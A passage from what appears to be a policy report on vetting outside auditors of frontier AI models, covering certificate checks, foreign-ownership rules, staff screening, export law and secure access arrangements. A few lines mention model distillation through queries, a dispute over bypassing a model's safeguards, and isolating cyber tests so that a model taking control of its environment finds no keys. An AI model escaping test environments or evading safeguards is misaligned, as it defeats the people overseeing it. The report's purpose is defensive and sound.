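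IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that the affair exposes a gap between what a report describes and what happens inside a supplier. Chio runs a company that sells supplier checks, and so has an interest in that conclusion. A developer can do the most important checks itself at almost no cost. It can ask the accounting firm named on a SOC 2 report whether it signed the report, and look up the firm's licence with the state board. For ISO/IEC 27001, it can search for the certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database, and look up the certifier in its accreditor's directory. It can also ask who chose the auditor. If a software vendor supplied the evidence, the template and the auditor, the developer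 should rely more on its own tests.

### Testing the controls and following the data

Even fairly modest security should include outside testing. RAND includes it from SL2 upwards, and considers blind spots the main danger at that level. Thieves took METR's key from a personal server that was one such blind spot. A developer should therefore ask for the audit firm's latest penetration test, a list of what the testers were not allowed to attack, and proof that the firm fixed the problems they found.

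A developer can learn as much from a few small tests as from a long questionnaire. It can name a file and ask who opened it last month, which the firm can answer only if it keeps usable logs. It can ask which accounts belonged to the last three people who left the firm and check that those accounts no longer work. It can also plant a harmless fake key among the audit files and see how long the firm takes to notice someone using it. A simple spending alert would probably have exposed METR's thieves sooner.

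The fifth step is to trace where the material goes after it reaches the firm. The US defence department's security requirements "flow down to subcontractors at all tiers" when those subcontractors process, store or transmit protected information. An AI developer can write the same rule into its contract. The rule should cover specialists who join for one part of an audit, cloud storage companies, transcription services and any AI service that reads the documents. AI services are easy to forget. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR and Redwood Research, during a six-day investigation of an incident at OpenAI, had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents because there were so many records. If an auditor does that in its own office, the company that runs the AI model also receives the developer's records.

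The contract should also set a deadline for the firm to report a breach. A reasonable deadline would be 24 hours after the firm first suspects a breach, even if it does not yet know what the intruder took, because the developer can't cancel keys or speed up repairs until it has been told. The firm should also have to report near-misses, such as METR's exposed connection in May, because a client would want to know that its material had been at risk.

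Deletion is harder to agree on because auditors have to keep the evidence for their conclusions. California will require registered auditors to keep supporting documents for at least ten years, and the defence department requires its assessors to keep theirs for six. A contract can let the firm keep the evidence that supports a finding and require it to delete everything else within a month of the final report. The deletion requirement should also cover backups and subcontractors' copies.

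Brundage and colleagues recommend making auditors contractually liable for breaches. This gives a firm a reason to take care, but it may not compensate the developer because, as they note, auditors have far less capital. A firm with a few million dollars could not pay for the loss of a training method worth billions, and its insurance would probably not cover the difference.

### How the Pentagon vets its own assessors

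The most complete model for checking an auditor's security comes from US defence contracting. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), many companies that handle sensitive unclassified information must pass a Level 2 assessment. This tests them against 110 requirements (DoD Inspector General, 2025). Private firms called CMMC third-party assessment organisations (C3PAOs) conduct these assessments. Because these firms learn where contractors' defences are weak, the Department of Defense examines the firms' own security before they start.

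The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires an applicant to disclose its foreign interests on Standard Form 328 and go through a national security review. The applicant can continue only if the department finds nothing disqualifying. It must report any later change to its answers within 15 business days, and it loses its approval if the department then finds something disqualifying.

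Next, government staff from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center assess the applicant's own network against the same Level 2 requirements that the firm will apply to contractors. The department therefore follows the rule that an auditor should protect a secret as well as the company it audits does, and it does not rely on another private firm to check this. An applicant that passes receives no CMMC certificate, so the proof of passing is its official approval as an assessor.

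Everyone at the firm who takes part in assessments must also pass a Tier 3 background investigation, which covers national security eligibility but does not grant a security clearance. Anyone ineligible for that investigation must meet an equivalent standard. The requirement also applies to the person who checks the quality of the team's work, but it does not clearly cover an IT administrator who can open every file but never joins an assessment. An AI developer copying this scheme should vet anyone with access to the files.

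A private accreditation body, the Cyber AB, then authorises the firm. For full accreditation, the firm has 27 months from authorisation to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. Infosec Institute's *C3PAO certification guide* lists further conditions, including a commercial background check on the company, evidence of financial stability, and a new foreign-ownership review every three years.

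The scheme took five years to go from an announcement to compulsory outside assessments, even though it used security requirements that already existed. The department announced the current version in November 2021 and published the final rule in October 2024. According to the *CMMC Primer* from RADICL, a security vendor, the requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, outside Level 2 assessments became mandatory a year later, and the rollout will continue through 2028. Only several dozen firms were approved to carry out assessments in late 2025, while the department expected more than 76,000 companies to need one eventually. A similar scheme for AI auditors would have far fewer companies to serve, but if it took as long, it would not be ready for the first Illinois audits in 2028.

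Two other government schemes place less emphasis than CMMC on the security of the firm's own network. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US federal agencies, relies on assessors that a private body accredits under ISO/IEC 17020 with some added requirements. These assessors must declare foreign interests every year, but the government does not inspect their networks as it does under CMMC. The UK's CHECK scheme, run by the National Cyber Security Centre, approves companies that carry out penetration tests on government systems. It focuses on the testers, who need security clearance, and team leaders must also prove their technical skill. An AI auditor that tests a developer's monitoring by attacking it does similar work to a CHECK team, so a government designing a credential for such auditors could combine CHECK's test of skill with CMMC's inspection of the firm's network.

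### Firm A's certificate and its cloud supplier

Suppose a developer wants Firm A to test an unreleased model and review the developer's internal risk reports. Firm A is the imaginary 40-person firm whose security certificate covers only its head office.

The first two steps show that Firm A would need SL2 for its key to the unreleased model and SL3 for the risk reports and interview notes that describe training methods. The certificate does not help much with either, because it excludes the cloud subcontractor and perhaps staff who work from home.

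Firm A would probably reply that its cloud supplier has its own certificates, as large suppliers usually do. These are good evidence that strangers cannot walk into the supplier's data centres, but they do not show how Firm A set up its account, who has the administrator password, or whether a folder is open to the internet. Firm A makes those choices, and customer mistakes of this kind are a common cause of cloud storage leaks.

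The developer should therefore test Firm A's account of its security directly. It can ask one of the 28 staff who do not see audit material to try to open a client file, and ask for the names of everyone with administrator rights, including any at the cloud company. If 15 people can open the files and Firm A had counted 12, the developer has found a discrepancy that no certificate would have shown. It should also check the cloud supplier's terms for how soon the supplier reports a breach, whether it uses subcontractors, and how long deleted files remain in backups.

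On these facts, Firm A could reasonably begin the model tests once it has passed the account checks and the developer has put a spending limit on the key and begun logging its use. Firm A should not receive the risk reports until it has included its cloud account in an outside examination and shown that it could catch a disloyal employee. In the meantime, the developer could let Firm A's staff read the reports at the developer's office. Firm A's ownership needs a separate check.

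### Whether only large consultancies could qualify

One objection to such demands is that small specialist firms could not afford them. Many of the people best at testing frontier models work at nonprofits and small companies, so the result might be an auditor that has strong security but no staff who understand the model.

The available figures partly support the objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that a basic frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. The defence department estimated in its 2024 rule that an outside Level 2 assessment, with the yearly declarations that follow, would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, or $35,000 a year. That estimate excludes the larger expense of meeting the requirements. Suppose a small audit firm also spends $400,000 a year on two security specialists and their equipment,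 an invented figure used for illustration.

| Firm's yearly income | Security cost | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| One basic audit at $450,000 | $435,000 | 97% |
| Four basic audits, $1.8 million | $435,000 | 24% |
| A consultancy earning $50 million | $435,000 | Less than 1% |

A firm with one client could not survive on those terms, and one with four would have to raise its prices. The consultancy would actually pay more than $435,000, because it has more staff and systems to protect, but it could spread the cost much more widely.

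A firm that holds little sensitive material can avoid most of that expense. An evaluator with query access needs careful key management, which costs far less than two specialists. Only a firm that wants to keep training methods or weights in its own systems needs the full programme. If auditors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, much of the cost moves to the developer, which can better afford it.

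Strict vetting does not itself require a large firm. The CMMC rule requires an assessment team of at least two people and a separate quality reviewer, so a firm with three qualified people could in principle meet it. Size is also poor evidence of security, as Deloitte's breach showed.

Developers can reduce the burden further by agreeing to accept the same outside assessment of an audit firm. If six clients each sent their own questionnaire and penetration testers, a firm of 40 people would spend a lot of time dealing with them, and the clients would probably learn less than from one thorough examination they had all helped design.

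## Checking owners, funders and staff for foreign ties

A firm with excellent security can still pass on secrets or slant a report because of who owns it, who pays it or who can give its staff orders. A foreign tie is a relationship that gives a foreign government, or someone who answers to one, the power to influence an auditor's findings or obtain what the auditor holds. This power matters even if no one has used it, because a developer has to decide whether to accept an auditor before the audit starts.

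### Five kinds of tie

The table ranks the ties by how much power they usually give a foreign government, with the strongest at the top.

| Tie | What it is evidence of | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state owns the firm | The state can choose the managers and ask for files as the owner | That it has done either |
| A foreign investor holds a minority stake | Some access to information, and perhaps a board seat or a veto | Control, which depends on the shareholders' agreements |
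| A foreign funder or client provides much of the income | The firm would suffer if the money stopped | Any right to see other clients' secrets |
| Staff live, work or have close family where a foreign state can compel them | The state could order or pressure them to help it | Disloyalty, or that anyone has pressured them |
| Staff hold a foreign passport | Which export rules apply to them | Their loyalty, contacts or exposure to pressure |

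The order can change from case to case. A client that provides most of a firm's income has more influence than an investor with 2 percent of its shares. The country also matters, because US rules are strictest about "foreign adversaries", the governments that the Commerce Department names as hostile, including those of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, has ranked some of these ties similarly. In *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), the FCC reasoned that a government can most easily coerce a test laboratory it owns, but can also influence one whose employees and testing are under its jurisdiction.

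Other US definitions group very different ties together. The FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) sets disclosure rules for companies with broadcasting, wireless and other licences. Its definition of foreign adversary control covers companies owned by an adversary government, but also all citizens of an adversary country who are not American citizens or permanent residents, wherever they live. A Chinese researcher who has spent 20 years in London is therefore in the same category as a Chinese state company. That does limited harm in a disclosure rule, which usually means more paperwork, but a rule on who may work on an audit needs finer distinctions.

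### How the Pentagon deals with foreign owners

The most developed American system for dealing with foreign owners covers contractors that handle classified information. A contractor is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, reviews most of these contractors.

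The review begins with Standard Form 328, which CMMC assessors also have to file. A company must state on the form whether foreigners hold 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, whether any of its directors or senior managers are not US citizens, and whether it owes money to foreigners. It must also state whether one foreign source provided at least 5 percent of its income last year, or all foreign sources together at least 30 percent. An AI developer could ask an audit firm the same questions to learn about the firm's lenders and clients as well as its shareholders.

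A "yes" does not disqualify the company. Officials consider how sensitive the information is, how large the foreign stake is, whether a foreign government backs it, and that government's record of espionage. They then choose a remedy that matches how much power the foreign owner has over the company.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, with no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board formally records the stake and undertakes to keep the owner away from classified information |
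| Minority stake with a board seat | Security control agreement | The owner keeps the seat, but at least one outside director with a US security clearance joins the board |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | Cleared outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives, and the most secret material may stay off limits |
| Effective ownership or control, where officials want the owner kept out of the business | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens cast the owner's votes; the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the company |

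These remedies let a company keep foreign money while denying the investor most of the power that normally comes with it. They work best when the owner respects contracts, because a proxy board can refuse a shareholder's improper request but cannot stop a foreign intelligence service from bribing an engineer.

Most AI audit firms could not use the system. To enter it, a company must need access to classified information and have a government agency or an already cleared contractor as its sponsor. A firm that works only for private developers has no such sponsor. A developer could copy the milder remedies into a contract, for example by requiring the auditor's board to keep all client material from an investor, but no government inspectors would check compliance.

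### The rule for telecoms test laboratories

The closest precedent for an ownership rule for AI auditors covers the laboratories that test phones, routers and other radio equipment before sale in the United States. Like AI auditors, these laboratories see confidential details of unreleased products and write reports that others rely on.

The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) excludes any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include foreign adversaries and the companies on several US government lists, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A direct or indirect stake of 10 percent of the equity or votes counts as ownership.

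A smaller stake, or none, can still lead to exclusion if the prohibited entity has the power to decide important matters. Signs of such power include being able to appoint senior managers, set the operating budget, make policy on confidential information, or dismiss employees who have access to sensitive technology. Funding alone can also lead to exclusion, because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terms and definitions* (2025) covers a laboratory whose activities another entity finances or subsidises "in whole or in majority part". An AI audit nonprofit with no shareholders would fail that test if most of its income came from a Chinese state foundation.

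Every laboratory must certify that it has no prohibited owner or controller and name everyone who holds 5 percent or more. It must update the information within 30 days of a relevant change, and it loses recognition if it gives false information or fails to provide any. The FCC publishes the ownership reports so that manufacturers can check a laboratory before they hire it. The FCC set the disclosure threshold at 5 percent because special voting rights can give a small shareholder a lot of power, and because several small shareholders can act together.

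The rule also applies to the bodies that accredit the laboratories, because the FCC reasoned that a hostile government could otherwise "simply move upstream" and influence the accreditor. Accreditors would not have solved the problem on their own, since they judge whether a laboratory is competent and do not consider national security. Accreditation for AI management systems has the same gap, because it treats ownership only as a threat to impartiality.

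The industry raised several objections. The Telecommunications Industry Association wanted to start with laboratories wholly owned by prohibited companies. The regulator replied that a laboratory with 99.99 percent Chinese ownership would then pass. A trade group for testing companies thought disclosure would be enough. The regulator answered that disclosure alone would not exclude any laboratory, and that officials would have to judge each one separately, leaving the industry no clear rule to follow.

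A2LA, an American accreditor, argued more convincingly that its assessors are technical experts, not financial analysts, and cannot trace shareholders. The FCC largely accepted this. Laboratories certify their own ownership, and an accreditor is at fault only if it knowingly or negligently helps to hide an owner. But a laboratory may not know who is behind its investors. An ownership check for AI auditors would need someone who can read fund agreements, and technical accreditors probably do not employ such people.

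The FCC began to enforce the rule on 8 September 2025 by starting proceedings against seven laboratories that the Chinese government owned or controlled, according to an FCC press release (2025). The recognition of four more had already expired. By the end of the month the FCC had acted against 15 laboratories, and in February 2026 it withdrew recognition from six more. Its 2026 order gives the total as 21 in one place and 23 in another, and the list of 23 includes one name twice.

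These removals affected a market that relies on foreign laboratories. In 2024, laboratories in the United States tested only 3.6 percent of the devices that received FCC approval, and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5 percent. The FCC acknowledged that its removals had reduced testing capacity, and it created a faster review for new technologies tested in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements. A strict rule for AI auditors could cause a worse shortage, because there are far fewer of them and no spare firms to take over the work.

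### UL Solutions and the Cyber Trust Mark

A check on shareholders would have missed the ties to China that led the FCC to investigate UL Solutions, an American product-testing company. The FCC had chosen UL as lead administrator of the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for smart devices with good cybersecurity. News of the investigation emerged in June 2025. NTD's *FCC Reviews ‘Internet of Things’ Accrediting Program Over China Security Concerns* relayed a Fox News report on an internal FCC document, which said that UL had "deep ties to China" despite its domestic ownership, citing a joint venture with a Chinese inspection company and test sites in China. The Epoch Times could not verify the document.

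UL withdrew on 19 December 2025. In its letter, quoted in Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026), UL said it had completed much of the role's foundational work and mentioned "other considerations". The timing suggests that the investigation was one of them, but UL did not say so. Nobody has shown that UL's Chinese business affected its work on the label. The regulator later listed UL-CCIC, whose name matches the joint venture's, among the laboratories it no longer recognises.

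The dispute also delayed the programme. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* reported that the regulator had approved 11 laboratories to test products but needed a new lead administrator to manage them. If a government relies on one organisation to run a scheme for AI auditors, it should therefore examine the organisation's joint ventures and foreign offices before appointing it, while an alternative is still easy to find.

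### When foreign law keeps inspectors out

A foreign government can also undermine an auditor's credential by preventing anyone from checking the auditor's work. China prevented the PCAOB, the US audit inspector, from making such checks for more than a decade.

US law requires the PCAOB to inspect any accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States, including firms abroad. Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect freely in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest international accounting firms for refusing to hand over audit papers. The affiliates said Chinese law forbade it. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but the PCAOB still could not inspect.

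In December 2020, Congress changed the incentives by passing a law that would stop trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut that period to two years. China signed an access agreement in August 2022, and PCAOB inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They reported serious deficiencies in seven. Eight audits are too few to judge Chinese accounting as a whole, but investors had relied on such firms for years without any inspector seeing their work. The firms' international names did not prevent this, because each national firm is subject to local law.

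An AI auditor with an office or data centre in China could face the same conflict, even if it had no Chinese shareholders and wanted to cooperate. An accreditor should ask every applicant which countries' laws could stop the applicant from handing over its working papers, because friendly countries have secrecy and privacy laws too. The accreditor should refuse to rely on work that it won't be able to inspect.

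### Firm A's 10.8 percent

Firm A, the imaginary audit firm, would have to answer harder questions about the fund that owns 18 percent of it. The Chinese state investor behind that fund has an indirect stake in Firm A of 10.8 percent measured by money, but perhaps 18 percent measured by votes.

The FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2018) gives a method for each, although the regulator wrote them for foreign stakes in telecoms licence holders, not laboratories. An indirect equity share is the product of the percentages along the chain, here 10.8 percent (0.60 × 0.18). An indirect voting share is calculated the same way, except that a link of 50 percent or more, or one that gives actual control, counts as 100 percent. If the investor's 60 percent of the fund includes 60 percent of its votes, the investor's indirect voting share is therefore 18 percent (1.00 × 0.18).

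The next table keeps the fund's stake at 18 percent and varies only the investor's position in the fund.

| Investor's position in the fund | Indirect equity in Firm A | Indirect votes in Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, without control | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 40%, with control | 7.2% | 18% |
| 50% of equity and votes | 9.0% | 18% |
| 60% of equity and votes (Firm A's case, if votes follow money) | 10.8% | 18% |

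If the fund's managers cast its votes instead, the fund's legal form matters. JD Supra's *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes for Petitions* explains that the FCC sometimes treats a member of a limited liability company as holding all the votes the company holds, even if the member owns only 10 percent of the company. This applies to "uninsulated" members, who have not given up their role in running the business.

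US rules would treat the same stake quite differently.

| Rule | Threshold | Result for Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Form 328 | Disclosure from 5% | Firm A discloses the stake, and officials decide what to do |
| FCC laboratory rule | Exclusion from 10% of equity or votes, or for control | Excluded on either figure |
| Foreign-investment review, "substantial interest" | 25% of votes | Below the threshold |
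| Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule | 50% | Below the threshold |

The laboratory rule covers "direct or indirect" ownership but gives no formula for calculating it. Firm A would fail whichever method officials chose, because both its figures exceed 10 percent. The 25 percent threshold comes from *Substantial interest*, a definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' rules for reviewing foreign investments in US businesses. It helps determine when the parties to an investment must notify the government, but officials can also examine some smaller stakes.

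The Affiliates Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in September 2025, extends export restrictions from companies on its lists to businesses they own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the US-China trade truce. Under the Treasury's similar rule for sanctions, an investor with a majority stake in a fund is treated as owning all of the fund's holdings. The fund's 18 percent stake in Firm A would therefore count in full, but Firm A would still be far below the 50 percent threshold. Even if the fund owned 49 percent of Firm A and the Chinese investor owned the entire fund, Firm A would remain below the threshold.

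A 50 percent threshold makes sense for deciding whether one company is effectively part of another, and exporters can apply it to thousands of customers. It is much too high for an audit firm, where an investor with a small stake and a board seat might learn a great deal. A 10 percent threshold will sometimes exclude a firm whose investor has no influence. The FCC's disclosure rule for licence holders addresses this by letting a company argue, with clear and convincing evidence, that an investor with 10 percent or more has no power over important matters. A sensible rule for AI auditors would require firms to disclose stakes of 5 percent or more, presume that a stake of 10 percent or more gives influence unless the firm shows otherwise, and test for actual control with no minimum stake.

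The control test is needed because owners can reduce their percentages without giving up control. If the fund sold 1.5 percent of Firm A to someone else, the investor's indirect equity would fall from 10.8 to 9.9 percent, but the investor could still direct the votes on the fund's remaining 16.5 percent.

A developer considering Firm A should ask for the fund's agreement, any right the fund has to a board seat or company information, and the names of the people who cast its votes. If the documents show that the investor has no say, Firm A could adopt a board resolution that denies the fund all client material. If they show that the investor has control, the fund should sell its shares or hand its votes to independent trustees. A developer that cannot get the documents should assume the Chinese state controls 18 percent of the votes and keep its training methods and lists of unrepaired flaws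 away from Firm A.

### Background checks, clearances and export rules

A commercial background check can confirm a person's identity, employment, qualifications and criminal record, and check their name against sanctions lists. It is cheap enough to run on everyone who sees audit material. It finds people who have lied or already been caught, so it would probably miss someone a foreign intelligence service had recently recruited.

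A US security clearance involves a much deeper investigation, with interviews, reviews of finances and foreign contacts, and continuing checks afterwards. Audit firms cannot simply buy clearances for their staff, because each person needs a sponsor and a job that requires access to classified information. Non-citizens can receive only limited access, and only in rare cases. In early 2025 the average top-secret case took about eight months, so Transluce and Apollo Research could both finish their current assessments at OpenAI before a newly nominated employee received a clearance.

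Where people work is easier to check. The FCC decided in 2026 that laboratories must report how many employees do recognised testing and where they do it. A2LA supported the change because a laboratory's staff may work remotely from another country. A testing company objected to the paperwork, and China's market regulator called the rule discriminatory under world trade rules, but the FCC rejected both arguments. To protect privacy, it requires only business addresses. An AI developer can ask an auditor for the same information, including where staff plan to work while travelling.

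A small audit firm could easily overlook its duties under export law. Under the US government's "deemed export" rule, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country of nationality. Showing someone a document can count as a release. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule, so checking only passports would misclassify many employees.

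Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a frontier model's answers can sometimes be controlled technology. A tester who tries to get a model to explain how to build a chemical weapon might succeed, and so receive information that a foreign national cannot legally have without a licence. The rule is hard to apply to capability testing because nobody can be certain in advance which answers a model will give, and the purpose of the testing is often to find out whether the model will produce controlled information.

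An employer can apply for a licence, but each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. Some exceptions allow releases to nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for military technology, government policy is to refuse them licences. An audit firm that receives controlled material has to consider these rules for its own staff, even if the developer has done so for its employees.

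State employment law can also limit what an employer may investigate. California requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a job candidate a counterintelligence assessment. This is a real difficulty, but without the rules, someone who loses a job over a cousin's employer or a mistaken identity would have no way to correct the record.

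### The June 2026 directive

Nationality can quickly become a condition of access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order expressly included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, which quotes the order. The stated reasons were national security and a disagreement over a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

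Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. After about two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began to restore access. The settlement covered only those two models. Just Security warns that the government could impose the same controls on any company's next model. It also cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether.

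The wording made no exception for auditors. It would have covered a British tester at an American nonprofit and almost everyone at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for an allied government. It could also have put an American developer in conflict with European law, because many of the experts the European Commission can appoint to evaluate a model would presumably count as foreign nationals. RUSI argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and that allied users now know they can lose access to a model overnight.

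An audit firm can prepare for another such order by recording which staff count as US persons under the export rules and giving each tester a separate account. If the developer can restrict accounts individually, part of the team could keep testing. The firm and its client should also agree in advance on how to report tests interrupted by an order, so that readers do not mistake an unfinished audit for one that found no problems.

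### Strict exclusion or graded access

The argument for excluding foreign nationals from sensitive audits is that a private firm can find out little about the pressures they may face. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and an employee with parents in China may have no safe way to refuse. A background check can't detect a threat that hasn't been made yet, and one mistake could cause a permanent loss. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Chinese engineer at Google with copying AI secrets while working with companies in China. A plain rule is also easier to apply fairly than a manager's impression of somebody's loyalty.

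But a rule that excluded all foreigners would also shut out citizens of close allies, including most of the staff at the UK AI Security Institute and many at Apollo Research, which began in London. Limiting the rule to citizens of adversary countries would solve that problem but still exclude a lot of talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and a count showing that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China. These figures cover AI researchers in general and include people who are now American citizens, so they overstate how many auditors a nationality rule would exclude. But frontier auditing recruits from the same group and is already short of people.

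Excluding foreign nationals also would not stop citizens from spying or leaking. Aldrich Ames, who sold CIA secrets to Moscow for nine years, was an American citizen with a top-secret clearance. The people who leaked the PCAOB's inspection plans and the Australian Treasury's tax proposals did it to get jobs and clients, and no foreign government was involved. A firm that thought excluding foreign nationals had solved the problem might watch its remaining staff less closely.

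The two sides disagree most about whether checks on individuals are good enough to replace a general ban. The Just Security article argues that they are, and proposes that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used for decades. These plans set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. For AI, the article adds a log of prompts to internal models and their outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

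The proposal bases the depth of each check on how much harm a person could do with their access. The article is about developers' employees, but its scale suits auditors just as well.

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, without unreleased models | Immigration status and sanctions lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking skills | A review of travel, continuing contacts, and business or financial ties with countries of concern |
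| Power to move model weights or switch off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review based on the government's clearance criteria, and continuing checks |

The middle level is adapted from a rule on military exports, which allows certain transfers if the employer screens staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries instead of judging them by nationality alone. An employer could then clear a Chinese-born tester with no remaining ties to China and reject an American with an undisclosed consulting contract in Beijing. The article accepts that for a few tasks, such as tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, the law may still require companies to exclude Chinese nationals whatever their contacts. Companies could let them do other work.

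The plan's weak point is that it depends on what people disclose. A small audit firm can ask about foreign contacts, but it has few ways to check the answers and cannot see intelligence files. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with security, including staff vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation on access. It is unclear whether audit firms would qualify for this help. If they did, a developer would have some reassurance about the auditors it let in, but an auditor would find it very hard to challenge a secret recommendation.

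For now, developers have good reason to be stricter about owners than about staff. A firm can usually replace an investor while its work continues, but if it loses its only specialist in biological risks, it may have to stop testing for them. If Firm A wanted to audit a frontier developer, replacing the fund would be a reasonable condition. Each of its 12 staff with access to audit material should get a check that matches the work they will do.

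## Limiting what an auditor can copy or take away

A developer with doubts about an audit firm can still use it for some work by limiting what a dishonest or careless auditor could take away. The developer cannot prevent every loss, because auditors have to learn something to reach a conclusion and can repeat what they learn. But it can keep the most damaging items inaccessible to the auditors, even if its checks on the firm missed something.

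Approving outside researchers gives a developer little protection once they have copies of its files. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection in their RUSI report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

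The four arrangements below are listed roughly from loosest to strictest. Most audits will need more than one, because some arrangements protect models and others protect documents.

### Logged remote queries

The auditor works from its own office and sends prompts to a model on the developer's computers. The developer logs every query, limits how many the auditor can send, and sets the auditor's access key to expire. The weights and internal documents stay with the developer, which needs to provide little more than an account and someone to watch the log.

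The developer can also see the auditor's test questions in the log, so the contract should specify who may read the log and exclude the people who train the model.

Queries can also miss a harmful ability that stays hidden until someone fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on new examples). The auditor may not know whether the model itself or a separate filter blocked a dangerous request, unless the developer lets the auditor switch the filter off. Queries also reveal almost nothing about whether the company follows its own procedures.

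Someone who sends enough queries can train an imitation of the model on its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models, as Hurel and colleagues recount. A query log helps against distillation only if somebody checks it for unusual patterns during the audit.

Auditors who test a model's hacking skills often connect the remote model to their own test environment, as Irregular did before this year's break-ins. In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the test environment, by default, from everything except the model, and to confirm this before each evaluation. It also asked them to use a live monitor that ends any run that goes outside the agreed limits, and to keep their access keys outside the environment so that a model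 that takes control of it does not find a working key there.

### Tests that the developer runs

The auditor can instead write the tests and scoring rules and have the developer run them and return the results, so the auditor needs no access to the model. This suits tests whose answers could be dangerous or subject to export rules, such as questions about chemical weapons, because the developer can return a score and withhold the model's answers.

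When the developer runs the tests, it pays for staff and computing time, but the larger drawback is that the results are less credible. The auditor cannot tell from a table of scores whether the developer used the right model, tried hard to draw out its abilities or left out a bad run. The developer also sees every test question.

Auditors can reduce these problems without asking for much more access. They can hand over the questions just before the run starts, watch it, and repeat a random sample under their own control. Brundage and colleagues propose using a statistical signature of a model's behaviour to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. None of these steps would reveal a second, riskier model that the developer had not mentioned.

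### A supervised room on the developer's premises

Internal risk reports, incident records and training documents need a different arrangement. The auditor reads them in the developer's building on the developer's device, without a phone or memory stick, and a member of staff controls what leaves the room. Companies considering a merger already do something similar by putting sensitive files in a "clean room". Only a "clean team" can see the files, and its members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer can also divide the material so that no single auditor sees all of it.

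Having auditors read records in a supervised room prevents bulk copying, but not memorising. It also takes a lot of time, because auditors must travel and staff must supervise them, and a small firm may be unable to spare its best people for weeks. If the records run to many thousands of pages, the auditor will need search tools or an AI model inside the room, and will have to trust the ones the developer provides.

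The auditor cannot tell in the room whether the files are complete. The developer chooses what to put there, and an auditor who reads only those files may never learn that an incident report is missing. Interviews help, and so does the right to pick entries at random from a full index. The developer can also see which files the auditor opens and guess where the inquiry is heading.

### Tests on weights that nobody can copy

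Some tests require access to the model's internals. The auditor may want to see which internal signals accompany a lie, use the model's calculations to find the inputs most likely to break its safeguards, or fine-tune it to look for dormant abilities. For these tests, the developer can load the weights onto a sealed system. The auditor sends in test code, and the system runs it on the model and releases only approved results.

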